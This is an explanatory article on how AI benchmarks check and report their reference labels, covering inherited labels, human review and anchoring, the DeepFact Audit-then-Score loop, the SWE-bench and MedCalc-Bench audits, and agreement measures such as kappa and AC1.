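# How AI benchmarks report the checking of their reference labels: audit trails, human review and agreement, subset by subset

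## Reference labels, slices and what it means for a label to be checked

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's outputs on them. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and the EU's AI Act relies on them for judging accuracy and risk. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes the typical item as an input paired with a desired output. Researchers call this desired output the reference, the gold answer or the ground truth. "Ground truth" overstates how reliable these outputs are, because the people and programs that produce them make mistakes. A plainer term is *reference label*, meaning the answer, verdict or test that a benchmark treats as correct.

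To compute a score, an evaluator gives the model each input and collects an output $\hat{y}_i$. A scorer compares that output with the reference label $y_i$, and the score is the share of the $N$ items on which the two match:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \text{ matches } y_i]$$

This formula does not include the true answer, so when the label $y_i$ is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point and a model that gives the same wrong answer gains it.

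What counts as a match depends on the kind of label. The simplest label is a letter or number from an answer key, which the output has to equal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, alone or with other methods. A label can also be an annotator's judgment. In *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026), annotators sorted Arabic posts containing the word for anxiety by whether the writer was, for example, expressing personal distress, joking or voicing political worry.

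SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and the label for each task is a test suite. The model submits a code change without seeing the tests and passes only if every test succeeds, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For open-ended work, the label may be a rubric decision. For example, someone decides that a good answer to a patient's question must mention kidney function, and a grader then awards or withholds the point.

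### Where labels come from

Many labels come from an earlier dataset. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing ones. A label reused without being checked again is an *inherited label*, and it keeps any mistake it had. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found reasoning errors from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in benchmarks built on it, sometimes across many generated variants of one question. The original purpose of the data also matters. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) traces label errors in a collection of scanned documents to category tags that non-specialists had applied to material indexed for litigation.

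Other labels come from hired annotators. Using a single annotator is cheap, but there is no second opinion to compare. With several annotators, a benchmark needs *adjudication*, which means settling their disagreements. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, one expert reviews every sample, a second reviews the cases that need another look, and a third decides when the first two disagree.

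Language models can also vote on a label, as they do for e-commerce products in *SynthAVE* (2026). The vote settled the label in 88.9% of cases, and *SynthAVE* checked only a sample of these. The remaining 11.1%, where the models disagreed, went to one human expert. The paper estimates an error rate of 2.37% for the voted labels and roughly zero for the expert's, but the second figure is an assumption because there was no second human judgment to test it against.

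Finally, a program can compute the label from a rule. Land and Bikel found that such rules were the most common source of the bad labels they inspected. RM-Bench pairs an answer containing a planted error with an untouched answer, and labels the untouched one as better. When the untouched answer is forced to be terse and the flawed one is detailed, the flawed one may well be more useful. A second program can check computed labels, but it may share the first program's errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that passed a replay check because the check and the label generator had them in common.

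### Slices, provenance and guarantees

Only 33.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed draw their items from a single source, so one file often contains labels with different histories. Suppose a team publishes 1,000 multiple-choice questions on pharmacy practice. It copied 500 of them, along with their answer keys, from an older exam collection, and a pharmacist wrote the other 500. For 300 of the pharmacist's questions, a second pharmacist read each question with the key visible and approved or amended it. For the other 200, two outside pharmacists later solved every question without seeing the key, discussed the mismatches, and corrected six wrong keys.

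| Slice | Where the keys came from | What happened next | What the team can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 inherited | An older exam collection | Nothing | The name of the collection |
| 300 reviewed once | The team's pharmacist | A second pharmacist read each question beside its key | Its word that the review took place |
| 200 audited | The team's pharmacist | Two outside pharmacists solved every question blind | A count of errors (6 of 200) and notes on each question |

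A *slice* is a subset of items that share some property, in this case the way people made and checked their labels. *Label provenance* is where a label came from, who or what decided it, and what happened to it afterwards. The *label guarantee* is the part of that provenance that a paper can demonstrate for a slice. Even if the exam collection had excellent examiners, their care adds nothing to the guarantee unless the team can show what the examiners did.

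Four more terms are easily confused. *Human review* means that a person examined an item and judged its label, whether or not they saw the existing one. An *audit* is a later check of existing labels, on all items or a sample, that yields a count of errors. An *audit trail* is the retained record of the individual judgments, evidence, decision rule and versions, from which an outsider can reconstruct a single label. An *agreement measure* is a statistic for how often independent judgments match, either raw or corrected for chance. If the two outside pharmacists gave the same answer on 188 of the 200 questions, their raw agreement was 94%. This is separate from the count of errors in the labels, which was six wrong keys.

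An audit trail, human review and agreement can each exist without the others. If three language models answer a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, two of them choose B, and a script stores the prompts, answers, model versions and majority rule, anyone can reconstruct how B became the key, even though no human has looked at it. *From Small to Large* (2026) is close to this case. In its audit of medical answer keys, a language model judged 612 keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. Of 136 objections, 125 stood. The paper releases both rationales so that clinicians can examine them, so the audit has a trail but, so far, no human review.

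The pharmacy team's 300 reviewed questions are the reverse case. A competent person read all of them, but the file holds only the final letters, so a year later nobody can tell which keys the reviewer changed, or why. Outsiders have a similar problem with EHR-Bench, because its public release omits the item-level records of the experts' reviews. A trail can also have gaps. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, has thirteen entries that record a change without the reasoning. It notes the gap in those entries rather than making up a justification afterwards.

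Two reviewers can agree on a label and both be wrong. Two pharmacists trained on the same superseded guideline, for example, will pick the same outdated dose. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such errors in their own data. Their two annotators, working independently, agreed on 511 of 1,000 posts. When Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed those 511 against the written guidelines, they changed 120 of the labels, or 23.5%. In 57 of the 120, both annotators had labeled the post "not interpretable", and the review changed the label to "sociopolitical anxiety" under a rule about news reports.

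The reviewers could also be wrong. Their guidelines overlapped on this point, and a further annotator who saw none of the earlier labels matched the final ones on only 60.5% of a random 200 posts. Calling all 120 original labels mistakes would therefore be too strong, but agreement alone had clearly not shown that they were correct. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) makes the general point in terms of reliability, which measures whether annotators are consistent with one another but not whether their ratings capture the thing of interest.

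### "Our labels were validated by experts"

The pharmacy team could put this sentence in its paper without feeling dishonest, because pharmacists did examine 500 of the questions and examiners presumably vouched for the old collection. But a reader will take the sentence to cover all 1,000 questions, and can't tell that nobody on the team checked half of them. The reader also can't tell that the reviewer of the 300 saw each key before judging it, which makes it easy to agree, or that an error count exists for only 200 questions.

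That count does not apply to the inherited questions, which other people wrote under different rules. Error rates can differ widely between sources. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, used three frontier models to audit a group of Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items overall, but the share ranged from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in another.

An honest version is two lines longer: two pharmacists solved 200 questions without seeing the keys and found six wrong keys, since corrected; one pharmacist reviewed 300 with the key in view; and 500 came unchecked from an older collection. Some real benchmarks report in this much detail, although Eriksson and colleagues note that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom benchmark data were made. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam,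 a widely used test of expert knowledge. They verified 668 without changes, revised and re-verified 1,143, and released the remaining 689 as uncertain, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

### Wrong labels and bad questions

A label is wrong when the question has a right answer and the label is something else. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The question begins "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags there are, but the label is 2. Changing the label to 14 fixes the item. The paper also describes a GSM8K problem in which a farmer has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. No label can fix this problem, because the fault is in the question. Vendrow and colleagues corrected wrong labels and discarded items with bad questions.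 Out of 300 SVAMP problems, they relabelled 3 and discarded 27.

The balance differs elsewhere. For about half of the items removed in the *Jais 3* audit, at least two of the three judging models attributed the fault to the answer key. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the share of incorrect labels at about 12% for ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark. They also found that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the benchmark's 1,000 classes, so no label from those classes can be correct for them.

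When the reference label is a test suite, a fault in the label can be hard to distinguish from a fault in the question. One SWE-bench Verified task describes a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three. In its audit of that benchmark, OpenAI classed such cases as "wide" tests, a fault in the label. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, renames the category "underspecified prompts", a fault in the question. The mismatch is the same in both, and it could be repaired by changing either the tests or the task description.

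A question can also be clear and have a correct reference label, yet test the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues point to maths problems from exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on these problems would not predict how well a model calculates with large numbers. This is a failure of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Auditing every label in such a benchmark would not fix this, because the labels can all be correct.

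### Near the top of the scale

A few wrong reference labels hardly affect a benchmark on which models get half the questions right. But by early 2025, frontier models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K, and Vendrow and colleagues found errors in about 5% of its questions, so the share of flawed questions was about as large as the models' error rate. On the 1,000-question pharmacy benchmark, a model that scores 95% misses 50 questions, and a label error rate of 3% would mean 30 wrong labels.

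Developers often retire a benchmark on the ground that all the remaining misses are noise, which risks overlooking real model failures. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fifteen benchmarks and found that label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of them, but the rest included real failures. For example, when asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

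Models may also be closer to a perfect score than their results suggest. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been scored as incorrect. In the three benchmarks built from exercises, exams and similar problems, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. Many of the other 148 were *grader errors* rather than bad labels, in which the question and the key were both sound but the scoring program failed to recognise a correct answer written in another algebraic form.

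The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark in February 2026. The company had engineers re-examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, when the best model was failing 19%. Three experts had independently reviewed each of those problems before release.

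## Human review: what the reviewers saw, decided and changed

SWE-bench Verified is named for its three-engineer review, in which OpenAI narrowed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench down to 500. One of the 500 has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails.

The engineers may have been careful. The tests and the official fix fit together when read side by side, and working out what a programmer would do with only the description takes a separate effort. What a review catches depends on who does it, how many people check each item, what information they have and what they can do about a bad label. The term "human-reviewed" covers every combination of these, from a pharmacist solving each question from scratch to a project lead approving machine-written labels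 in batches.

### What the reviewer has in view

| What the reviewer sees | What this catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Plausible wrong labels, because nothing suggests them to the reviewer | The reviewer's own slips, which look just like label errors |
| The question and its existing label | Glaring errors, quickly | Plausible wrong labels |
| The question and a model's suggestion | Details that a tired reader overlooks | Mistakes for which the model argues well |
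| The question alone, then the label or suggestion | Plausible wrong labels and overlooked details | Errors that the reviewer and the model share |

Showing reviewers an answer is risky because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect for answers from a language model. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt touched on. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's picks, each in a different format: plain text, text labelled as coming from an AI, or highlighted boxes in the form.

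Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, and the note about AI made little difference. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, but its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

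The annotators' behaviour would not have revealed this. They took no less time with suggestions than without, felt more confident, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often. They also agreed with one another more because all five had seen the same suggestion, so high agreement in an assisted review is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse. Schroeder and colleagues also note that domain experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But the result is a problem for any benchmark that scores a model against labels people made while looking at that model's output.

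One remedy is to delay the model's suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for inferring attributes of a speaker from text, revealed them only after annotators had recorded their own judgments. The model still caught cases that annotators had missed in batches of more than 10,000 labels. In one case, annotators had not applied the vegetarian label to an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian.

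### What the reviewer may do about a bad label

What reviewers can and must do matters as much as what they see. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomized experiment, 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. If rejecting a label takes more work than accepting it, a high acceptance rate partly reflects that extra work. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

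Some reviewers can only keep or drop an item. The review behind SWE-bench Verified worked this way, so the remaining items have their original labels. Dropping items also changes what a benchmark covers. Reviewers who can correct a label don't have to drop the item, but they may introduce mistakes of their own.

In weaker forms of human review, a person only signs off on a finished product. *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can carry out causal analyses in economics. Claude agents drafted its 23 reference designs and checked them against the source papers, and the human team approved them in batches. Zhang and colleagues disclose that independent experts did not make these references, though another team could have described the same procedure as human review.

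### How often experts are right on their own

A description of the review procedure doesn't show how often the reviewers were right. Organisers can estimate this by mixing in *known-answer items*, whose correct labels they already know, without telling the reviewers which items these are. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this for claims in deep research reports, which are long literature surveys that AI agents write from web searches. The reviewer labels each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, based on the published evidence, and one false part makes the whole sentence count as false. Checking a single hard claim can take hours.

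The reviewers worked under favourable conditions. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. The students wrote the research questions themselves and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They knew the batches contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

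About a quarter of the items were known-answer claims. To make false ones, the team altered real sentences from the reports. In one, they swapped the two studies that the sentence cited. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed a trait from one of the factors behind better listening scores to the primary factor. This method takes little work because the team only has to confirm that the edit made the sentence false. For true items, they chose narrow claims with an explicit citation, and a model and then a person checked that the citation supported the claim.

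Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly (87 of 143), while reporting high confidence. This is a poor result, since 120 of the claims contained a planted error and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored about 84%. Even if the experts' 56 mistakes included all 23 true claims, they missed at least 33 planted errors. The test mostly measures how well people notice a subtle falsehood in a plausible sentence, so the score is not an estimate of how accurate expert labels are in general. The experts' accuracy could well have been higher on the other test claims, of which only 27% were unsupported.

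### The Audit-then-Score loop

Huang and colleagues concluded that experts would do better judging disputes than assigning labels on their own. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, treats the benchmark as a series of versions. In version $t$, each claim $i$ has a label $y_i^{(t)}$ and a written rationale.

1. Experts label every claim without help, which gives version 0.
2. An AI agent, the *challenger*, checks every claim and returns its own verdict $\hat{y}_i$ with a rationale.
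3. If the verdict matches the current label, the label stands. If not, the dispute goes to an *auditor*, who may be an expert or another agent.
4. The auditor compares the two rationales and accepts the challenger's verdict only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
5. Accepted verdicts replace the old labels, which gives version $t+1$.
6. The challenger then receives its score, measured against the new version.

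In symbols, the update is:

$$y_i^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_i & \text{if the auditor accepts the challenge} \\ y_i^{(t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger agent as the challenger each time. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1. The second was the team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, on the same model, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The experts did not know how good each agent was, and they were told that both the agents' verdicts and their own could be wrong. From the second round on, they had to write a rationale for every change. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to about 80% in the first round, about 86% in the second and 90.9% (130 of 143) in the third.

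Huang and colleagues also break the known-answer claims down by who was right before and after an audit. Their percentages fit the first audit round and convert to these counts:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
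| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0.0% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The experts used their own judgment when the agent disagreed with them. They kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the agent was wrong, and gave way in 32 of the 40 where the agent was right and they were wrong. The agent alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%, so the pair did better than either party alone. Schroeder's crowdworkers were much more easily swayed, probably because the task was different. The experts could look up the evidence, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the agent's.

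The 16 claims on which both were wrong show that the loop misses an error when the challenger makes the same mistake as the benchmark. With no dispute, nobody reviews the label again unless a later challenger disagrees with it.

The study also has no comparison group of experts who took a second look without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Huang and colleagues say that returning repeatedly to the same claims encouraged experts to reconsider them carefully.

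Settling cases by agreement also keeps the experts' workload manageable. The number of test claims that needed expert work fell from 621 in the initial round to 361, 247 and 182 in the audit rounds. The experts worked more than 400 hours on the whole benchmark, with 65.5% of that time in the initial round and 21.1%, 7.7% and 5.7% in the three audits. But settling cases this way also meant that some claims came back to an expert in every round, while others may have had only the first, unassisted review. Experts working unassisted scored 60.8% on the known-answer items.

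### One benchmark, several kinds of label

The finished benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports. Details in the paper show that the labels do not all have the same backing, although Huang and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as the product of one initial round and three audit rounds, with a "final expert verdict" on each claim.

The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, including the 143 known-answer items. About a month after the audits, the experts saw how the team had built these items and confirmed the intended label for all but one (99.3%). Huang and colleagues do not say whether the release uses the experts' verdict or the known answer for the 13 items that the experts still had wrong after the last round.

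Nobody knows the true answers for the other 478 test claims, so the 90.9% carries over to them only if experts judge ordinary claims about as well as doctored ones. In the same follow-up, experts labelled these 478 claims again, and 92.7% of the new labels matched the old. But each claim went back to the same expert, who could again see every agent's verdict and rationale. The experts stood by their decisions, but an expert who had been persuaded by a bad argument would probably find it persuasive again.

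The remaining 323 claims, from five computer science reports, form the validation set, which developers use for tuning. In-house annotators labelled them. Huang and colleagues do not report how many annotators there were, how they did on known-answer items, how many claims each round reopened, or whether anyone repeated the consistency check. These details may matter because, in the in-house pilot, a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slower and made more errors on a report from a neighbouring branch. Second annotators also often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more correct.

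### Does the benchmark favour the agent that helped correct it?

DeepFact-Eval challenged the labels in two of the three rounds, and it also has the highest score in the results table. It scores 83.4% when running on GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best rival system. The GPT-5 version, which made the last round of challenges, scores 87.2%.

The scoring rule builds in an advantage. A label changes only when the challenger disagrees with it, and it changes only to the challenger's verdict. If the auditor accepts $a$ challenges out of $N$ claims, then

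$$\text{score on version } t+1 = \text{score on version } t + \frac{a}{N}.$$

So an audit can raise the challenger's score but not lower it. This is fair if every accepted challenge was right. But in the first audit round, experts accepted 4 of the 23 challenges to correct labels. A rival that got those four claims right would lose four points, while the challenger would gain four.

But SmolAgents was also a challenger and scored only 68.8%, so taking part does not guarantee a good result. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims, where the truth did not depend on any agent, although Huang and colleagues do not give the rivals' scores there. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks that it had not helped to build. On ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions with model answers, experts rejudged 30 disputed sentences without seeing the original label or the agent's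 verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, some disputes went to a blind comparison of rationales. Experts felt able to settle ten of these and preferred the agent's side in only four.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the reasoning style of its challengers and auditors. They propose several safeguards:

- Maintainers keep checking accuracy on the hidden known-answer claims, and start an audit only when a challenger beats the current benchmark on them.
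- Experts re-audit the labels once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.
- Every release has a version number and a log of changes, and every reported score names its version.

They also tested a stricter rule, under which a label changes only if an expert and a second agent both accept the challenge. With this rule, accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so it was not clearly better.

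These safeguards would reveal a general decline in quality, but they would be less likely to reveal a small bias towards one agent's habits on ordinary claims. The risk of such a bias will grow, because the plan is for agents to do most of the future auditing. A more direct test would score each verifier on both the latest version and the version from before its own challenges. The saved versions make this possible, but the published comparison uses only the latest.

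Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on their causal-analysis benchmark. They gave models the reference design for each task and measured how much more often the models' code then produced the right estimate. On the original 23 tasks, the models' combined success rate rose a lot, and the gain remained without the two Claude models, which are related to the models that drafted the references. On the two newest tasks, success rose from 1.1% to 28.6%, and the entire gain came from the Claude models. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the Claude models are simply stronger or share unwritten conventions with the agents that wrote the references.

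### Physicians recompute medical scores

MedCalc-Bench asks a model to read a patient's notes and calculate a clinical score, such as a rating of consciousness or kidney function. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and a script computed the label. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's creators then manually reviewed all 1,047 test items. The paper's own audit still estimated that at least 27% of the labels were likely wrong or impossible to compute. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. In another, the script counted one component of a coma score twice.

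Ye and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each label together with its derivation, and it objected to 279 labels in at least four of five runs. A physician chose seven of these from his own specialty, read the model's criticism and agreed with it every time. In a second pass, the model computed each score five times from only the note and the question, and it reached a stable answer on 887 items. For 286 of these items, or 27.3% of the test set, the model either gave an answer materially different from the original label or concluded that the score could not be computed.

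In the third pass, three physicians from the research team worked out the scores for 50 of the 286 disputed items, one physician per item. Ye and colleagues report that in most of these cases the physicians saw neither the original nor the recomputed label. The physician's answer matched the recomputed label on 37 of the 50 items (74%) and the original label on 10 (20%).

The 50 items came from the worst disagreements, so the 20% doesn't measure the accuracy of the original labels as a whole. The new labels did not match the physicians' answers on 13 of the 50, so for disputed items they are better than the old ones but far from a gold standard. The physicians sided with the original label on a fifth of the items they reviewed. If that rate held for all 286 disputed items, about 229 would have bad labels, or 22% of the test set, which is a little below the headline figure. But the model never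 reached a settled answer for another 160 items, and some of those labels must be wrong as well.

Blind recomputation also revealed problems that correcting the labels would not solve. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, but the question does not specify which day to score. Guidelines differ on how to convert methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplies high doses by 12, and current guidance multiplies by 4.7. Two careful physicians could therefore disagree with the label, and with each other, without either making a mistake. With only one physician per item, Ye and colleagues could not measure how often that happens.

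The creators of MedCalc-Bench have since released a version called MedCalc-Bench-Verified. Ye and colleagues found no explanation of how anyone had verified it.

### Engineers and agents examine the same tasks

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July 2026, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and failed attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews, one agent-assisted and one mostly human, which allows a rare comparison between the two approaches.

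| | Agent-assisted review | Human campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined each task | Several runs of a coding agent, then one researcher | Five experienced software engineers |
| What they worked from | The full code repository, in which the agent could run tests; the researcher read summaries | The description, the tests and the official fix, and afterwards the filter's analysis |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
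| Tasks whose main fault was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Where the agents had named a kind of fault, the engineers named the same kind in 74% of cases. The engineers found several faults in one task more often than the agents did.

The biggest gap concerned tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. One possible reason is that failed attempts show few signs of this problem. To spot such a test, a reviewer has to imagine a bad solution that would pass it. A benchmark that relied on agents alone would then tend to keep tasks that are too easy to pass, and its scores would be too high.

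The engineers formed a first judgment before seeing the machine's analysis, which protects against anchoring. But they could consult the analysis before choosing a final label, and OpenAI does not report how many changed their minds. Some of the 74% agreement may therefore reflect the analysis's influence rather than independent judgment. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any faults the filter missed.

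### One blinded reader

Another part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark consists of 259 economics papers labelled by the votes of language models. The labels record which family of research method a paper uses and whether the effect it reports is positive or negative. To check the labels, a single annotator labelled 30 of the papers from the originals, without seeing the votes or the resulting labels.

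The annotator's method label matched the models' majority label on 18 of the 30 papers (60%), or 18 of 25 (72%) if the five papers with no majority are excluded. The breakdown by vote is the most useful result for users. The annotator agreed with the majority label on all nine papers where at least three of the four models had given the same label, and on nine of the 16 where only two had. The labels for the direction of the effect matched on 10 of 21 papers. In most of the mismatches, the models had voted "unclear" where the annotator saw a direction.

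The sample favoured papers on which the models disagreed, so agreement over all 259 papers is probably higher than 60%. Only one annotator reviewed the sample, with no second pass, so it is impossible to tell which label was right in any given mismatch. Zhang and colleagues changed no labels as a result. They use the check as a warning about which labels to trust and treat scores on this part of the benchmark only as a diagnostic.

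### What "human-reviewed" has to state

For the phrase to carry information, a paper needs to give these facts for each slice:

- who the reviewers were, what qualified them for these particular items, and whether they belonged to the team that built the benchmark;
- how many people judged each item, and whether they did so separately;
- what they could see when they first committed to an answer, including the existing label and any model's suggestion, with the model's name;
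- what they could do about a bad label, and how many labels they kept, changed, removed or left open;
- which items got a second look, and what triggered it;
- how the reviewers did on known-answer items, if there were any.

Each of the 478 ordinary test claims in DeepFact-Bench had one reviewer, a PhD student who had published in the field. The student first judged the claim alone, then reconsidered it if an agent disagreed, after seeing the agent's verdict and reasons. The auditing agents were SmolAgents on GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 and on GPT-5. On doctored claims in the same batches, the students were right 60.8% of the time before the audits and 90.9% after them. The DeepFact-Bench paper does not report how many labels changed on the ordinary claims.

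## Agreement measures and what they leave out

When several people label the same items separately, a benchmark's makers can count how often the labels match. Papers usually report this as a percentage or a coefficient such as kappa. The figure measures only how consistently those people labelled the items they shared, though readers tend to treat it as a measure of the labels' overall quality.

### The measures

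*Raw agreement* ($P_o$) is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. Careless annotators also agree some of the time, and very often when almost every item belongs in one category. Two reviewers who each approved a random 95% of answer keys, without reading any, would agree on about 90%.

Chance-corrected coefficients try to subtract this kind of agreement. Most of them have the form

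$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance. In the table, $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that the first and second annotator put in category $c$, $\bar p_c$ is that category's share of everyone's labels pooled together, and $k$ is the number of categories.

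| Measure | Chance term | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | Any categories, as a baseline to print beside a coefficient |
| Cohen's kappa | $P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$ | Two annotators who both label every item, unordered categories |
| Fleiss's kappa | $P_e = \sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}$ | Three or more annotators, the same number of labels on every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | $D_e$, an expected disagreement | Any number of annotators, missing labels, ordered or numerical scales |
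| Gwet's AC1 | $P_e = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_c \bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$ | Unordered categories, one of which dominates |

With more than two annotators, Fleiss's kappa counts agreeing pairs. If $n$ people label item $i$ and $n_{ic}$ of them choose category $c$, the share of pairs that agree is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1),$$

and $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. Three annotators who split two to one form one agreeing pair out of three.

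Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = 1 - \sum_c \frac{N_c(N_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, $N$ is the total number of labels and $N_c$ is the number in category $c$. For unordered categories, as here, $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn from the whole pool differ. On an ordered scale, a distance function makes a disagreement between 1 and 5 count for more than one between 4 and 5. With two annotators, alpha pools their labels, as Fleiss's kappa does, so it differs from Cohen's kappa when they use the categories at different rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, is therefore slightly inaccurate in equating alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators.

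*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

### Ninety agreements out of a hundred

Suppose two pharmacists each examine 100 answer keys and mark every key as sound or faulty. They agree on 90. Here are two ways that could come about:

| | Both say sound | Both say faulty | Only the first says faulty | Only the second says faulty | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
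|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skewed labels | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the balanced case, each pharmacist calls half the keys sound, so $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ and kappa is $0.4/0.5 = 0.80$. In the skewed case, each calls 95 keys sound, so $P_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. This is above the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is negative, at $-0.005/0.095 \approx -0.05$. AC1's chance term in the skewed case is $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, which gives $0.805/0.905 \approx 0.89$. When two annotators use two categories at the same rates, the chance terms of kappa and AC1 add up to 1, so a higher chance term for kappa means a lower one for AC1.

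Low kappa despite high raw agreement is called the *prevalence paradox*, and many papers treat AC1 as the solution. But each of the ten keys marked faulty here was marked by only one pharmacist, so the review gives no evidence that the two can identify the same faulty key. Readers can't see this from the AC1 of 0.89, nor can they see from the kappa of −0.05 that the pharmacists agreed on the other 90 keys. A paper should publish the table of four counts, because it shows both facts and lets readers compute whichever coefficient they prefer, whereas they usually can't recover the counts from a coefficient.

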